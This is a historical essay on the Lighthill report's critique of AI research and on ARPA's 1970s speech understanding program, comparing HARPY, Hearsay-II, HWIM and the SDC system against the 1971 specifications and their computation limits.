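Lighthill complained that heuristics came from people, so the intelligence in the program was really the programmer's, and that they worked only in narrow areas and would not scale up to a large body of knowledge. Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He thought the first complaint missed the point, since AI researchers were studying how to express knowledge so that a machine can use it. He called the second "almost an act of faith", because nobody could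 yet know how far heuristics could be extended.

Sutherland and McCarthy both denied that the combinatorial explosion was new to AI researchers. According to McCarthy, they had recognized it from the beginning, and a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. Sutherland and McCarthy were right, and Lighthill's own account describes researchers already using heuristics against it. His charge that researchers had failed to recognize its implications fits only part of the field. McCarthy conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for theorem proving.

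Lighthill's doubt about scale was harder to answer, because he was asking whether methods would work on problems of almost any size, and no experiment of the time could settle that. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, and Winograd's program did not show what would happen in a world larger than a tabletop. ARPA had avoided the general question in its final specifications by fixing the vocabulary at 1,000 words.

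### Whether category B was a field of its own

The most important objection was that Lighthill had defined category B so that it could only fail. Sutherland kept the letter but said it should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not a brain uses them and whether or not they are the cheapest way to do a job. McCarthy made a similar case in his review, arguing that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who or what is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

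Michie used the example of flight. Aircraft engineers and biologists who study birds share the science of aerodynamics. Wind tunnels are equipment for testing its theories, and nobody would call them the bridge between the two groups. He thought robots were equipment in the same sense, though he admitted that the science they were used for was still primitive.

This science had already produced some results, including alpha-beta pruning, a method for searching for moves in games such as chess. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it at least a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move, it can drop that move without examining the other replies, because none of them could make it better than the first. The method works for many two-player games, and it is neither a product for industry nor a theory of the brain.

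Needham basically agreed with Lighthill, but he mentioned another result, the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem. Under this theorem, a program that uses estimates of the remaining distance to look for the shortest route is certain to find it if the estimates are never too high. Needham accepted this as a general principle about heuristics but doubted that there were many more to find.

McCarthy's best evidence was a mistake in the report, where Lighthill wrote that the human knowledge in a chess program lay in its evaluation function, the formula that scores each position. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experiments showed that programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play. The rules for choosing which moves to examine therefore mattered more than the scoring. Researchers learned this general lesson about problem solving from programs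 with no practical use.

The defenders were less convincing when they justified category B by pointing to its by-products. Sutherland credited it with new programming languages and ideas that had spread to the rest of computing. Needham replied that many of these ideas were older or came from elsewhere. One of Sutherland's examples, which he had presented as a recent insight, was that a program cannot finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had come across this idea sixteen years earlier in computational linguistics, and it was not new then.

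Longuet-Higgins took a position between the two sides. He agreed with Lighthill that AI's main scientific value was what it could reveal about human thought. But he thought Lighthill focused too much on the brain's hardware, and expected more from programs that expressed theories of how people see, reason and use language. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work. He also sympathized with Sutherland's version of category B, because problems such as instantly drawing on a wide range of knowledge came up in many areas.

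Category B had its own questions and a few good answers that did not depend on A or C, so Lighthill's finding that it made a poor bridge did not show that it had failed as research. Michie himself had helped to suggest the bridge. Agar notes that Michie's 1964 survey of British computing for the council showed two areas, automation and brain research, joined by a bridge with a question mark. The resemblance is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his map on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

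AI had its own questions, but that did not make the field productive. McCarthy listed several faults that Lighthill had missed. The first was what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what others can learn from it. Pierce had made much the same complaint about speech recognition five years earlier. McCarthy judged AI to have been "only moderately successful", which is fairly close to Lighthill's opinion of categories A and C.

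### Judging by past promises

Lighthill judged the field as a whole mainly by what researchers had earlier promised. He wrote that people had entered AI around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, and that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

Lighthill anticipated the objection that it might be fairer to judge robot research by what it had achieved than by early expectations. He replied that scientists were still making wild predictions. Respected researchers had written to him that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He argued that a council hearing such forecasts in 1972 would be wise to check how earlier ones had turned out.

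That was a reasonable thing for a funder to do, and McCarthy's review partly supports it. He wrote that the inventors of some general schemes for intelligence had published mistaken predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. Sutherland called the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the merit of the work. They had no bearing on whether a theorem was true, but a sponsor that had paid for research because of a forecast had good reason to care about the forecast.

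Lighthill's report does not name the forecasters whose promises he meant, or set out what they predicted, by when, and what happened. He judged everyone in the field by the hopes of its boldest members. A researcher who had promised the council only a better method for analyzing pictures, and delivered it, would still have failed by that standard. The council had never made it a condition of its grants, and could have asked instead whether each project it funded had done what its proposal said.

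The lack of a target also made the verdict hard to test. Lighthill found it discouraging that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy replied that he would be disappointed if they were no better by 1978, because he would then lose a £250 bet. The bet, which McCarthy lost, specified a task, a level of play and a date, so it came closer to a capability target than anything in Lighthill's survey.

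Edinburgh's robot project might have benefited from an agreed target. By 1973, according to Howe, FREDDY II could automatically assemble objects from a heap of parts. If the council had asked for that in 1968, for example, Edinburgh could have pointed to a success. Without an agreed target, Lighthill could reasonably say that robots were nowhere near human ability, and Michie could just as reasonably reply that the robot was not meant to match it.

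Two of the replies suggested better ways to judge the work. Longuet-Higgins wanted to ask exactly what each technological project was meant to achieve, what resources it would need and how likely it was to succeed. Those questions cover much of what a capability target contains, but not when it should be met or who decides whether it has been. Michie thought researchers should choose their own problems and funders should judge them by whether they advanced computer programming. His test suited exploratory work better, but it was so vague that few competent groups would have failed it.

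In June 1973, the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London. McCarthy (1990) later recalled an exchange that the BBC left out. He had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, which left McCarthy "completely floored". McCarthy's memory may not be exact, since he dates the debate to 1974. If he remembered the reply correctly, Lighthill was at least as hard on his own subject as on AI. But according to McCarthy, other specialists kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances, which suggests that Lighthill's impatience was a poor guide to when a funder should stop.

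### What happened to British funding

The report is commonly said to have ended funding for AI. Bundy (2019), who had come to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, says in the abstract of a talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, that the report led to "a drastic reduction in funding for AI" in Britain and across the world. This period of reduced funding later became known as an AI winter.

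An overview accompanying the online edition of the report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. It also states that AI research continued, and that the next attempt at a major program came only in September 1982. Howe gives a similar account. Neither source gives the council's annual spending on AI before and after 1973, so they are much stronger evidence that Britain went years without a large new program than that funding collapsed.

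The University of Edinburgh made the best-documented changes. A committee under Norman Feather recommended in 1974 that the university keep AI research but reorganize it. The university replaced its School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department and gave Michie a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. The quarrels had begun well before Lighthill wrote his report, so the reorganization might have happened without it.

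In the new department, David Warren developed a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. His version strongly influenced Japan's large Fifth Generation computing project in the 1980s. Alan Bundy studied how a program can reason about its own search for a solution to a mathematical problem, which is one way to limit the combinatorial explosion. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974 but remained small, with only four academic staff in the early 1980s.

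Rejecting Lighthill's advice would not necessarily have led to a large increase in funding. Sutherland, his strongest critic in the volume, thought Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of its work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately, because there were too few good people to use it. He wanted five to seven years of generous support for anyone who could make a real contribution, along with American computers and more students. Michie objected strongly to Sutherland's view of British work. The council's own long-range computing panel had also given contrary advice, recommending special encouragement for machine intelligence.

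The claim is weaker for the rest of the world. American researchers noticed the report, and Agar records that Nils Nilsson and ten others wrote to Flowers about it in May 1973. But ARPA had turned toward military work years before the report, and it kept funding the speech program until 1976. Howe thinks the loss of confidence also reached the United States, but to a lesser extent.

British policy changed in the early 1980s. In September 1982 the council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the words "artificial intelligence". The council accepted the findings, and the work became part of the Alvey Programme, a government program of joint research between companies and universities that began in 1983. Needham had also changed his emphasis, and in a 1982 report with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer he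 recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Howe attributes the recovery to the growing number of practical applications, especially expert systems, which use specialists' knowledge to make decisions in a narrow area. Lighthill had praised this kind of program in 1972 when he wrote about DENDRAL, so Britain returned to AI largely through work he had approved of. The Edinburgh department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. Alvey also provided major funding over five years for an Edinburgh project to demonstrate real-time recognition of continuous speech, although Lighthill had dismissed earlier spending on ordinary speech as a complete waste.

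## The speech systems and the 1976 test

Britain's Science Research Council published Lighthill's assessment early in 1973. At that point, ARPA's speech program still had more than three years left, and Carnegie-Mellon already had a first system that handled connected speech.

### From five teams to three

*Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) contains accounts of the program by several people who had worked in it. One of them, Wayne Lea of the Speech Communications Research Laboratory in California, was reviewing the whole effort for the armed forces and put its cost at $15 million. ARPA paid five teams that built complete systems and four supporting groups: Lea's laboratory, Haskins Laboratories, Sperry Univac and a university group that moved from Michigan to Berkeley during the program.

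The supporting groups mostly studied speech itself. Lea's laboratory transcribed recordings, listed rules for how sounds change in running speech and analyzed a shared set of 31 test sentences. While at Sperry Univac, Lea had written a program that found about 90 percent of the major phrase boundaries in connected speech from the rise and fall of the voice alone. The system builders used only part of this work. According to Lea, they left out some results in the final rush to get restricted systems running, and stress and intonation were among the most obvious omissions.

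After ARPA reviewed the program in 1973, fewer groups were building separate systems. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had been building its own, one of which understood 62 percent of 71 spoken sentences, misunderstood 10 percent and found no interpretation for the rest. Walker reports that SRI joined with the System Development Corporation (SDC) after the review. SDC took charge of processing the sound, while SRI handled grammar, meaning, conversation and overall control. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested a preliminary system in 1974 but had no system in the final comparison. The remaining contenders were Carnegie-Mellon, BBN, and the partnership between SDC and SRI.

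### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Carnegie-Mellon demonstrated its first system, Hearsay-I, in June 1972. Reddy describes three modules, one each for sound, grammar and meaning. One module proposed a word and the others tested it. The program then extended whichever partial sentence had the best score, a method called best-first search. In a chess task, the meaning module used the current position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense as moves.

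After careful training on chess, Hearsay-I got 21 percent of sentences wrong. Over a wide range of tasks, it got 69 percent of sentences and 45 percent of words wrong. Best-first search is also inherently vulnerable to misleading first sounds, which lead the program to follow the wrong sentence until that sentence's score collapses and it has to go back and start on another.

James Baker's Dragon, which Carnegie-Mellon first demonstrated in April 1974, searched without backtracking. Baker put all the program's information about sounds, words and grammar into a single network, with a probability for each step from one point to the next. Every path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Dragon followed all the paths at once, from left to right, and chose the one that best matched the whole recording. Its average sentence error was 51 percent, well below Hearsay-I's,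 but it ran five to ten times slower because it never dropped a path, however unlikely.

### How HARPY worked

Bruce Lowerre built HARPY after comparing the design choices in these two systems. In his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, he kept Dragon's idea of a network, dropped its transition probabilities and searched only a few of the best paths in parallel.

Most of the work took place before anyone spoke. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues illustrate this in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) with a grammar that allows only six sentences. Each starts with "please" and continues either with "help me" or "help us", or with "show me" or "show us" followed by "everything" or "something". A compiler, a program that translates from one form into another, first turned the grammar into a network of words in which each route from start to finish was a permitted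 sentence. It took some shortcuts to keep the network small, so the result could be slightly looser than the original grammar.

The compiler next replaced each word with a small network of its possible pronunciations. Then it applied rules for the junctions between words, because people pronounce a word differently depending on its neighbors. In "please show", for example, many speakers turn the "z" sound at the end of "please" into the "sh" that follows. A program that accepted only a clear "z" there could reject the right sentence. For the 1,011-word task in the final test, the finished network had 15,000 nodes, and a large PDP-10 computer took 13 hours to compile it.

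When someone spoke, HARPY cut the recording into short segments and compared each one with stored templates of speech sounds. The templates came from the speaker's own tuning sentences. HARPY then matched the segments to the network in order, using a method called beam search. After each segment it did three things:

1. It extended every remaining path by one node and added the new node's score to the path's total.
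2. It found the path with the best total.
3. It dropped every path that was worse than the best by more than a fixed margin, called the beam width.

The number of paths HARPY kept therefore varied with the quality of the sound. When the recording was unclear, many paths had similar totals, so HARPY kept them all and slowed down. It kept few paths and sped up when one was clearly ahead. It typically had to match only about 3 percent of the network's 15,000 nodes, or about 450. Lowerre and his colleagues set the beam width by trial and error.

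### A network worked by hand

Suppose a machine accepts only three commands: "go up", "go on" and "no more". If each word counts as two sounds, every command has four. In a network where each node stands for a sound, the two commands that begin with "go" share their first two nodes.

The speaker says "go on", but a noise blurs the first sound. The program gives each possible match a penalty, with lower penalties for better matches. The first segment gets 3 as a "g" and 1 as an "n". The second gets 1 as the vowel in either "go" or "no". The third gets 4 as the vowel of "up", 1 as the vowel of "on" and 6 as an "m". The beam width is 2.

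| After segment | "go up" | "go on" | "no more" | Highest total kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | None |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | "go up", "no more" |
| 4 | – | 6 | – | 6 + 2 = 8 | None |

The last segment scores 1 as an "n", so "go on" finishes with a total of 6. "No more" led for the first two segments, but "go on", the right command, was close enough to stay in the beam until the third segment put it ahead.

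With a beam width of 1, the program would have dropped both "go" commands after the first segment, because their total of 3 was more than 1 worse than the best total. It would then have answered "no more", the only command left. A best-first program would have started on "no more" and had to backtrack. Dragon would have carried all three commands to the end and reached the right answer with slightly more work. Pruning saves little work in a network this small, but in a network of 15,000 nodes it saved enough to let HARPY keep many more doubtful paths than a slower program could.

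### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Carnegie-Mellon's largest effort was Hearsay-II, which used a different design. It consisted of separate programs, called knowledge sources, that each handled one kind of evidence, such as syllables, words or grammar. The programs communicated only by reading from and writing to a shared store called the blackboard, which held every current guess about the sentence, along with its position in the recording and a rating from 0 to 100. A scheduler chose which program to run next based on which guesses looked most promising.

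Erman and colleagues describe how Hearsay-II processed one spoken question: "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The user was searching a collection of abstracts on AI. From the sound alone, Hearsay-II proposed 90 words at various points in the recording, and four were correct ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"). Another program joined likely neighbors into four short sequences, or islands. Two were right ("are" at the start and "and Feldman" at the end), and two were wrong ("eight" and "Shaw and Marvin").

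The system then tried to extend its islands. The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and the system used the recording to rule out 277 of them. Of the 15 left, the best match was "Reddy", with a rating of 85, while the correct word, "any", got 65. A program working only from left to right would have continued with "are Reddy". Hearsay-II switched to the other end and worked backward from "and Feldman", finding "Feigenbaum", then "by", then "any". This joined the two correct islands into a complete sentence. The system checked whether any rival could still get a higher rating, found none and stopped.

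An experiment supported this approach. Hearsay-II got 33 percent of the test sentences wrong when it could start from islands anywhere in the sentence, compared with 53 percent when it had to start at the beginning. BBN and SRI found the opposite with their own systems. Erman and colleagues think the results differed because the other teams started from single words, whose ratings were much less reliable than those of sequences. Their explanation is fairly convincing, since Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single words.

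The design was flexible, but the first complete version did not run until January 1976. It got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The researchers replaced much of it and assembled the version for the final test in August, a month before the deadline.

### HWIM and the ships system

BBN called its system HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean". It acted as a travel budget manager's assistant and took requests such as "What is the round-trip fare to Chicago?" Like Hearsay-II, it first looked for words in the sound and then built outward from the best ones, but a central control program called the other parts directly. One part checked a doubtful word by synthesizing it and comparing the result with the recording.

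HWIM also had a more principled way than Hearsay-II to decide when to stop searching. Its designers used records of each part's past performance to put all the scores on a common scale. With one of its scoring methods, they could prove that the first complete sentence it found would have the best score of any it could find. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee and had to use a rule of thumb. However, a program may have to search much more to guarantee the best score, and the sentence with that score can still be wrong.

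SDC and SRI's joint system answered questions about American, Soviet and British ships. Walker's team printed a partial record of how it processed "Who built the Henry L. Stimson?" The program first found "whale", the name of a class of submarine, and then "by". The language rules did not allow "whale by", so it dropped that path. It then found "who" where it had found "whale", followed by "built". It briefly tried "it" as the next word, but rejected this because nothing earlier in the conversation gave "it" a possible meaning. Finally it matched the name of the ship and gave the answer, General Dynamics.

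SRI's researchers had little chance to improve this system because SDC's computer was removed immediately after the complete system first ran. They instead tested their parts with a simulation of SDC's sound processing. With a vocabulary of more than 300 words, the best version identified 73 percent of sentences, or 82 percent counting those with minor errors that would not have changed the response. These figures are weak evidence of performance on real speech, since the simulation supplied the hardest part of the task.

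### The test and its results

Carnegie-Mellon demonstrated HARPY on September 8, 1976. HARPY and Hearsay-II both answered requests to find documents, using the same 1,011-word vocabulary. Lea later collected the results of all four systems that processed real speech, and Erman and colleagues reprinted his comparison.

| | HARPY | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Document retrieval | Document retrieval | Travel planning | Data retrieval |
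| Vocabulary | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Branching factor | 33 | 33 and 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Speakers | 3 men, 2 women | 1 man | 3 men | 1 man |
| Tuning sentences per speaker | 20 | 20 | None | None |
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Semantic error | 5% | 9% and 26% | 56% | 76% |

Hearsay-II has two results because the researchers tried it with two grammars. They counted Hearsay-II as understanding a sentence if it produced exactly the same database query as it would have from a perfect transcript. This let a tester apply the study group's idea of a semantic error without judging what the speaker meant.

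HARPY's results can now go beside the final specifications of 1971.

| Final specification | HARPY in 1976 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Connected speech | Connected speech | Met |
| Many cooperative speakers of General American | Five speakers, including two women | Depends on the meaning of "many" |
| Quiet room | Computer terminal room | Harder than required |
| Good microphone | Close-talking microphone | Met |
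| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 sentences from each speaker | Depends on the meaning of "slight" |
| Only natural adaptation by the user | Hearsay-II, on the same task, required none | Probably met |
| 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words, which nobody had selected to sound different | Slightly harder than required |
| Highly artificial grammar, constrained task | Branching factor of 33, document retrieval | Met |
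| Graceful interaction | No score in the published comparison | Unmeasured |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% | Met, with half the permitted errors |
| A few times real time on a 100 MIPS machine | About a tenth of the permitted computation | Met easily |
| Demonstration in 1976 | September 8, 1976 | Met |

HARPY met every numerical specification. The only doubtful results are on specifications that the study group had left vague. On tuning, Reddy reports a separate test with spoken digits, in which HARPY got 2 percent of the digits wrong when it used templates for the individual speaker. With one set of templates for everybody, the error rose to 7 percent over 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system. Tuning therefore made a considerable difference even with a tiny vocabulary.

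HARPY was also the only system whose test was large enough to be convincing. Its 5 percent error on 184 sentences was about nine mistakes. A system with a true error rate of exactly 10 percent would do that well in only about 1 percent of such tests, assuming that the sentences are independent. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error was two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a system with a true error rate of 10 percent would do that well in 62 percent of tests. Hearsay-II's test was therefore too small to show whether its true error rate was above or below the limit.

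### Conflicting figures

Published scores for the same systems differ. Some accounts credit HARPY with 91 percent sentence accuracy, while Reddy gives a semantic error of 5 percent and a word error of 3 percent. These figures probably describe the same performance in different ways. If 91 percent is the share of sentences with every word right, HARPY made at least one mistake in about 17 of the 184 sentences. About nine of those sentences produced the wrong query, and the rest still produced the right one.

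The word error rate also fits. Hearsay-II's test sentences for the same task averaged seven words, which suggests that HARPY's test had about 1,290 words, 39 of them wrong. Spread over 17 sentences, those errors average just over two per sentence. Errors would tend to cluster because a wrong word changes which words the grammar allows next to it.

The figures for Hearsay-II are harder to reconcile. Reddy's paper of December 1977 gives a semantic error of 16 percent with the simple grammar that HARPY used, and 26 percent with a more complex one. Erman and colleagues wrote in 1980 that the system interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly. Their detailed results, from the end of 1976, show a semantic error of 9 percent on 23 sentences, and at least one wrong word in 19 percent of sentences.

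Reddy's figures came from about 100 training sentences that the researchers had used to develop Hearsay-II, while the 23 sentences were new to the system. Systems normally do better on their training data, but Hearsay-II did worse. The two tests may have used different versions of the program, and chance could also explain the gap. A system that misunderstood 16 percent of sentences on average would still make no more than two mistakes in 22 about 29 percent of the time. Reddy's figure comes from a larger sample, but the 1980 figure comes from a fairer test because the sentences were new. A cautious estimate of Hearsay-II's error rate is therefore around 10 to 15 percent, and neither figure should be treated as exact.

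The accounts of HWIM's results differ only in rounding. BBN's Jared Wolf wrote in his paper for Breaux and colleagues that the system understood about half of its test sentences, and Lea's comparison implies 44 percent.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Only HARPY and Hearsay-II worked on the same task with the same test data, and HARPY was more accurate and faster. Even this comparison does not show that HARPY's method was better. Erman and colleagues, who included Reddy and two other designers of Hearsay-II, gave three likely reasons for HARPY's higher accuracy: it could search more of the possibilities, it had better rules for the junctions between words, and its builders had tested and adjusted it much more. Only the first reason comes from the design, and the junction rules could also have been added to Hearsay-II.

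Almost everything differed between laboratories. HWIM's branching factor was 196 and HARPY's was 33, so HWIM's task allowed about 260,000 times as many possible seven-word sentences. HWIM also had no recordings to tune it to each speaker. Nobody reported running HWIM with Carnegie-Mellon's grammar or HARPY with BBN's, so there is no way to know how much of the gap between 5 and 56 percent came from the programs and how much from the tasks.

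Differences in grammar cannot explain all of the differences in error. SDC's branching factor was little more than half of HWIM's, yet its error rate was 20 percentage points higher. SDC's system also had to handle only one speaker, in a quiet room with a good microphone. This suggests that the programs differed in quality, or that some teams had got further with their repairs than others by September.

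The branching factor also had no single agreed value. For Hearsay-II's 1,011-word document task, Erman and colleagues give three averages: 10 words could follow any opening sequence in the grammar, 17 could follow any given word, and 40 could come next at the points that the test sentences actually reached. Lea's comparison lists 33. Comparing laboratories using figures based on different definitions could make a task look several times harder or easier than it was.

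One experiment at Carnegie-Mellon separated the effects of vocabulary size and grammar. The researchers ran Hearsay-II on 34 sentences with vocabularies of different sizes. With the tightest grammar, the semantic error was 5.9 percent with 250 or 500 words and 11.8 percent with 1,011. Loosening the grammar while keeping the vocabulary at 250 words raised the error to 20.6 percent. The sample was small, since 5.9 percent is only two sentences, but loosening the grammar seems to have raised the error more than quadrupling the vocabulary did.

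Lea concluded that future systems needed a common task, or a measure of difficulty good enough to show whether scoring 50 percent on a hard task was better than scoring 95 percent on a much easier one. During the program, his laboratory had studied whether a common task was feasible.

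## How the speech target allowed for faster computers

The laboratories in the 1976 comparison also used different computers, but the study group had allowed for that in 1971. Its final specifications required a response in "a few times real time" on a machine running at 100 MIPS, or 100 million instructions a second. Carnegie-Mellon ran HARPY on a 0.35 MIPS PDP-10, where, KubeDojo reports, it took 80 times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it. That was too slow for conversation, but HARPY easily met the speed requirement because the specified machine was nearly 300 times as fast as the PDP-10.

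### Instructions per second of speech

HARPY could pass on a slow computer because the requirement was in effect a limit on the amount of computation. Researchers measured this in MIPSS, the millions of instructions needed to process one second of speech. They multiplied the computer's speed in MIPS by the number of seconds it took to process each second of speech. HARPY took 80 seconds on a 0.35-MIPS computer, so it needed 28 MIPSS. The specifications allowed "a few" times real time on a 100-MIPS computer. If "a few" means three, the limit was 300 MIPSS, which is how Reddy read it. KubeDojo gives a range of 200 to 500 MIPSS, which corresponds to two to five times real time.

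The target allowed 300 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS), or 900 million for a three-second sentence. The PDP-10 would have needed about 43 minutes to execute that many. HARPY used 84 million and finished in 4 minutes.

Erman and colleagues reprint MIPSS figures for all four systems that processed real speech. The times below, calculated from those figures, are for processing a three-second sentence on each machine.

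| | MIPSS | Time at 100 MIPS | Time at 0.35 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 300 | 9 seconds | 43 minutes |
| HARPY | 28 | 0.8 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Hearsay-II | 85 | 2.6 seconds | 12 minutes |
| SDC | 92 | 2.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| HWIM | 500 | 15 seconds | 71 minutes |

Speed did not decide the outcome of the test. Three of the four systems were fast enough, and the fourth, HWIM, would have just qualified if "a few" meant five. HWIM failed anyway because it misunderstood 56 percent of its test sentences.

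The specifications also did not state whether the limit applied to the average sentence or to every sentence. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II ran between 2 and 20 times slower than HARPY. At 20 times slower, it would have needed 560 MIPSS, and a three-second sentence would have taken about 17 seconds on the 100 MIPS machine. Users would probably have minded delays that long much more than the average delay.

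### When a 100 MIPS computer could arrive

Neither Reddy nor Erman and colleagues explain whether the study group expected a 100 MIPS computer by 1976 or used it only as a unit of measurement. Both treat it as a unit, since they convert the requirement into MIPSS and count HARPY as a success on a slow machine. This reading also fits Lawrence Roberts's first instructions to the group, which played down any immediate need for real-time operation. But a group that wanted only a unit had no reason to pick such a fast machine. The members probably thought computers of roughly that speed would exist by the time speech systems were used for real work. Turn was also optimistic, expecting in 1974 that better digital technology and the results of speech research would make spoken communication with computers affordable within a few years.

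A laboratory with a PDP-10 could not have expected 100 MIPS in five years. Going from 0.35 to 100 MIPS is an increase by a factor of about 286, so speed would have had to double about every seven months. If it had doubled every two years instead, the laboratory would have had 2 MIPS by 1976 and 100 MIPS in about 1987. The largest scientific computers were already much faster than a PDP-10. A computer that started at 10 MIPS would have reached the target in five years if speed doubled every 18 months.

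The first Cray-1 supercomputer, which went to Los Alamos in 1976, came close to 100 MIPS. Its clock ran at 80 million cycles a second and it could start at most one instruction per cycle, so its maximum speed was about 80 MIPS. But a Cray-1 cost several million dollars, and ARPA's whole speech program cost $15 million. A 1971 prediction of 100 MIPS by 1976 would have been nearly right for the fastest computer in the world but badly wrong for the computers speech researchers could afford. Ordinary desktop processors reached about 100 MIPS in 1993, with Intel's first Pentiums.

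HARPY needed much less computing power than the target allowed. A 28 MIPS computer would have run it in real time, and one with just over 9 MIPS would have taken three times as long. Another option was to divide the work among several processors. According to Reddy, by late 1977 his colleague Oleinick had a version of HARPY running faster than real time for several tasks on C.mmp, Carnegie-Mellon's experimental multiprocessor.

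### Separating better methods from faster machines

ARPA could have asked for three times real time on the computers the teams had. On HARPY's PDP-10, that would have allowed only about 1 MIPSS. Hearsay-I needed 2 MIPSS even for chess, its best task. On a wider range of tasks, it needed 3 to 15 MIPSS, and Dragon needed 14 to 50. All of these systems would have failed, and the teams would have had to sacrifice accuracy to suit a computer that would soon be obsolete.

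Without a speed limit, a team could have relied on brute force, checking every possible sentence against the recording. With a branching factor of 33, there are about 43 billion possible seven-word sentences. If each check took 1,000 instructions, even a 100 MIPS machine would need almost five days to recognize one spoken sentence. The limit of 300 MIPSS ruled this out but still let researchers try methods that were too slow for their own machines.

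Counting instructions also meant that a team could not meet the target just by buying a faster computer. Hearsay-II's count fell from 85 MIPSS in September 1976 to 60 by the end of the year. A faster machine would have shortened the running time without changing the count, so the drop reflects changes to the program.

The limit's main weakness was that it was too high to distinguish the systems. A limit of 30 MIPSS, or three times real time on a 10 MIPS machine, would have been much more informative, because HARPY would have passed narrowly and the other three would have failed. But the study group could hardly have known that in 1971.

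### Memory, preparation and cost

HARPY needed few instructions per sentence partly because its compiler had already done much of the computation and stored the result. According to KubeDojo, HARPY's memory was 256K 36-bit words, or about 1.2 megabytes. The final specifications set no limit on memory, so a team could reduce its MIPSS by storing more.

Reddy wrote that HARPY's design took a lot of memory and would not easily extend to more than 10,000 words, the vocabulary size in the study group's initial specifications. He thought researchers could overcome this, and his group was building a system called Locust that kept the network in slower secondary storage and fetched parts of it as needed. Locust handled the 1,011-word vocabulary on a PDP-11 minicomputer with about the same speed and accuracy as HARPY on the PDP-10, but larger vocabularies had not yet been tried.

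MIPSS also left out the 13 hours it took to compile HARPY's network. Even at 0.35 MIPS, 13 hours amounts to 16 billion instructions, enough for HARPY to process about 195 three-second sentences. The true number was higher because the researchers compiled the network on a newer, faster model of PDP-10. A long compilation was only a minor nuisance for a fixed collection of documents, but it would have been a serious problem for a military file whose names changed every day.

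Carnegie-Mellon estimated that HARPY cost about $5 per sentence, according to KubeDojo. At that rate, the 184 test sentences would cost about $920. A system that used the full 300 MIPSS at the same price per instruction would cost about $54 per sentence.

Dennis Klatt pointed out in a review of the program that the specifications did not require cost effectiveness (summarized in Kender, 1977, *An Annotated Bibliography of Natural Language and Speech Understanding Systems*). ALPAC had judged machine translation largely on cost, but the speech teams did not have to show that a spoken question was worth $5 when the user could type it.

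Leaving cost out of the target was reasonable for a research prototype, since computing was getting cheaper. If the price of computing had halved every two years, a sentence that cost $5 to process would have cost 5 cents after about 13 years. But without a cost limit, a system could meet every specification and still be far too expensive to use.

### Neuburg's objection

In 1975, the year before the final test, Edward Neuburg published a critique of speech recognition research. In Kender's summary, one of Neuburg's claims was that success was due to increased computer power. If so, ARPA could have saved much of its money and waited for better machines.

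HARPY is strong evidence against this. Its PDP-10 was a model from the late 1960s, so a laboratory could have bought a computer at least as fast before the program began. HARPY also used less than a tenth of the computation that the study group had allowed, or between a seventh and an eighteenth if "a few" could mean two to five. KubeDojo calls HARPY's speed "primarily an algorithmic achievement", which seems right.

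HARPY also made fewer errors than Dragon with a similar amount of computation. HARPY used 28 MIPSS, within Dragon's range of 14 to 50, but made at least one mistake in about 9 percent of sentences, while Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong on average. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the method improved, but it is hard to explain by computer power.

Neuburg's argument is stronger if he meant the field's progress since the 1960s. Vicens's 1969 program took three or four times real time to process a sentence, while HARPY took 80 times real time. If their computers were about equally fast, HARPY used 20 to 27 times as much computation for each second of speech. Researchers had become willing to wait minutes for an answer, which gave them more methods to choose from.

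Computing power also affected how many experiments a team could run. Erman and colleagues write that HARPY was easier to test and adjust than Hearsay-II because it needed less processing. If HARPY's test sentences averaged 2.6 seconds, as Hearsay-II's did, all 184 would have taken about 11 hours on the slow PDP-10. A system that used all the computing the target allowed would have taken nearly five days. A team that can repeat its test overnight will find and fix mistakes much faster.

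### Sutton's account of the speech contest

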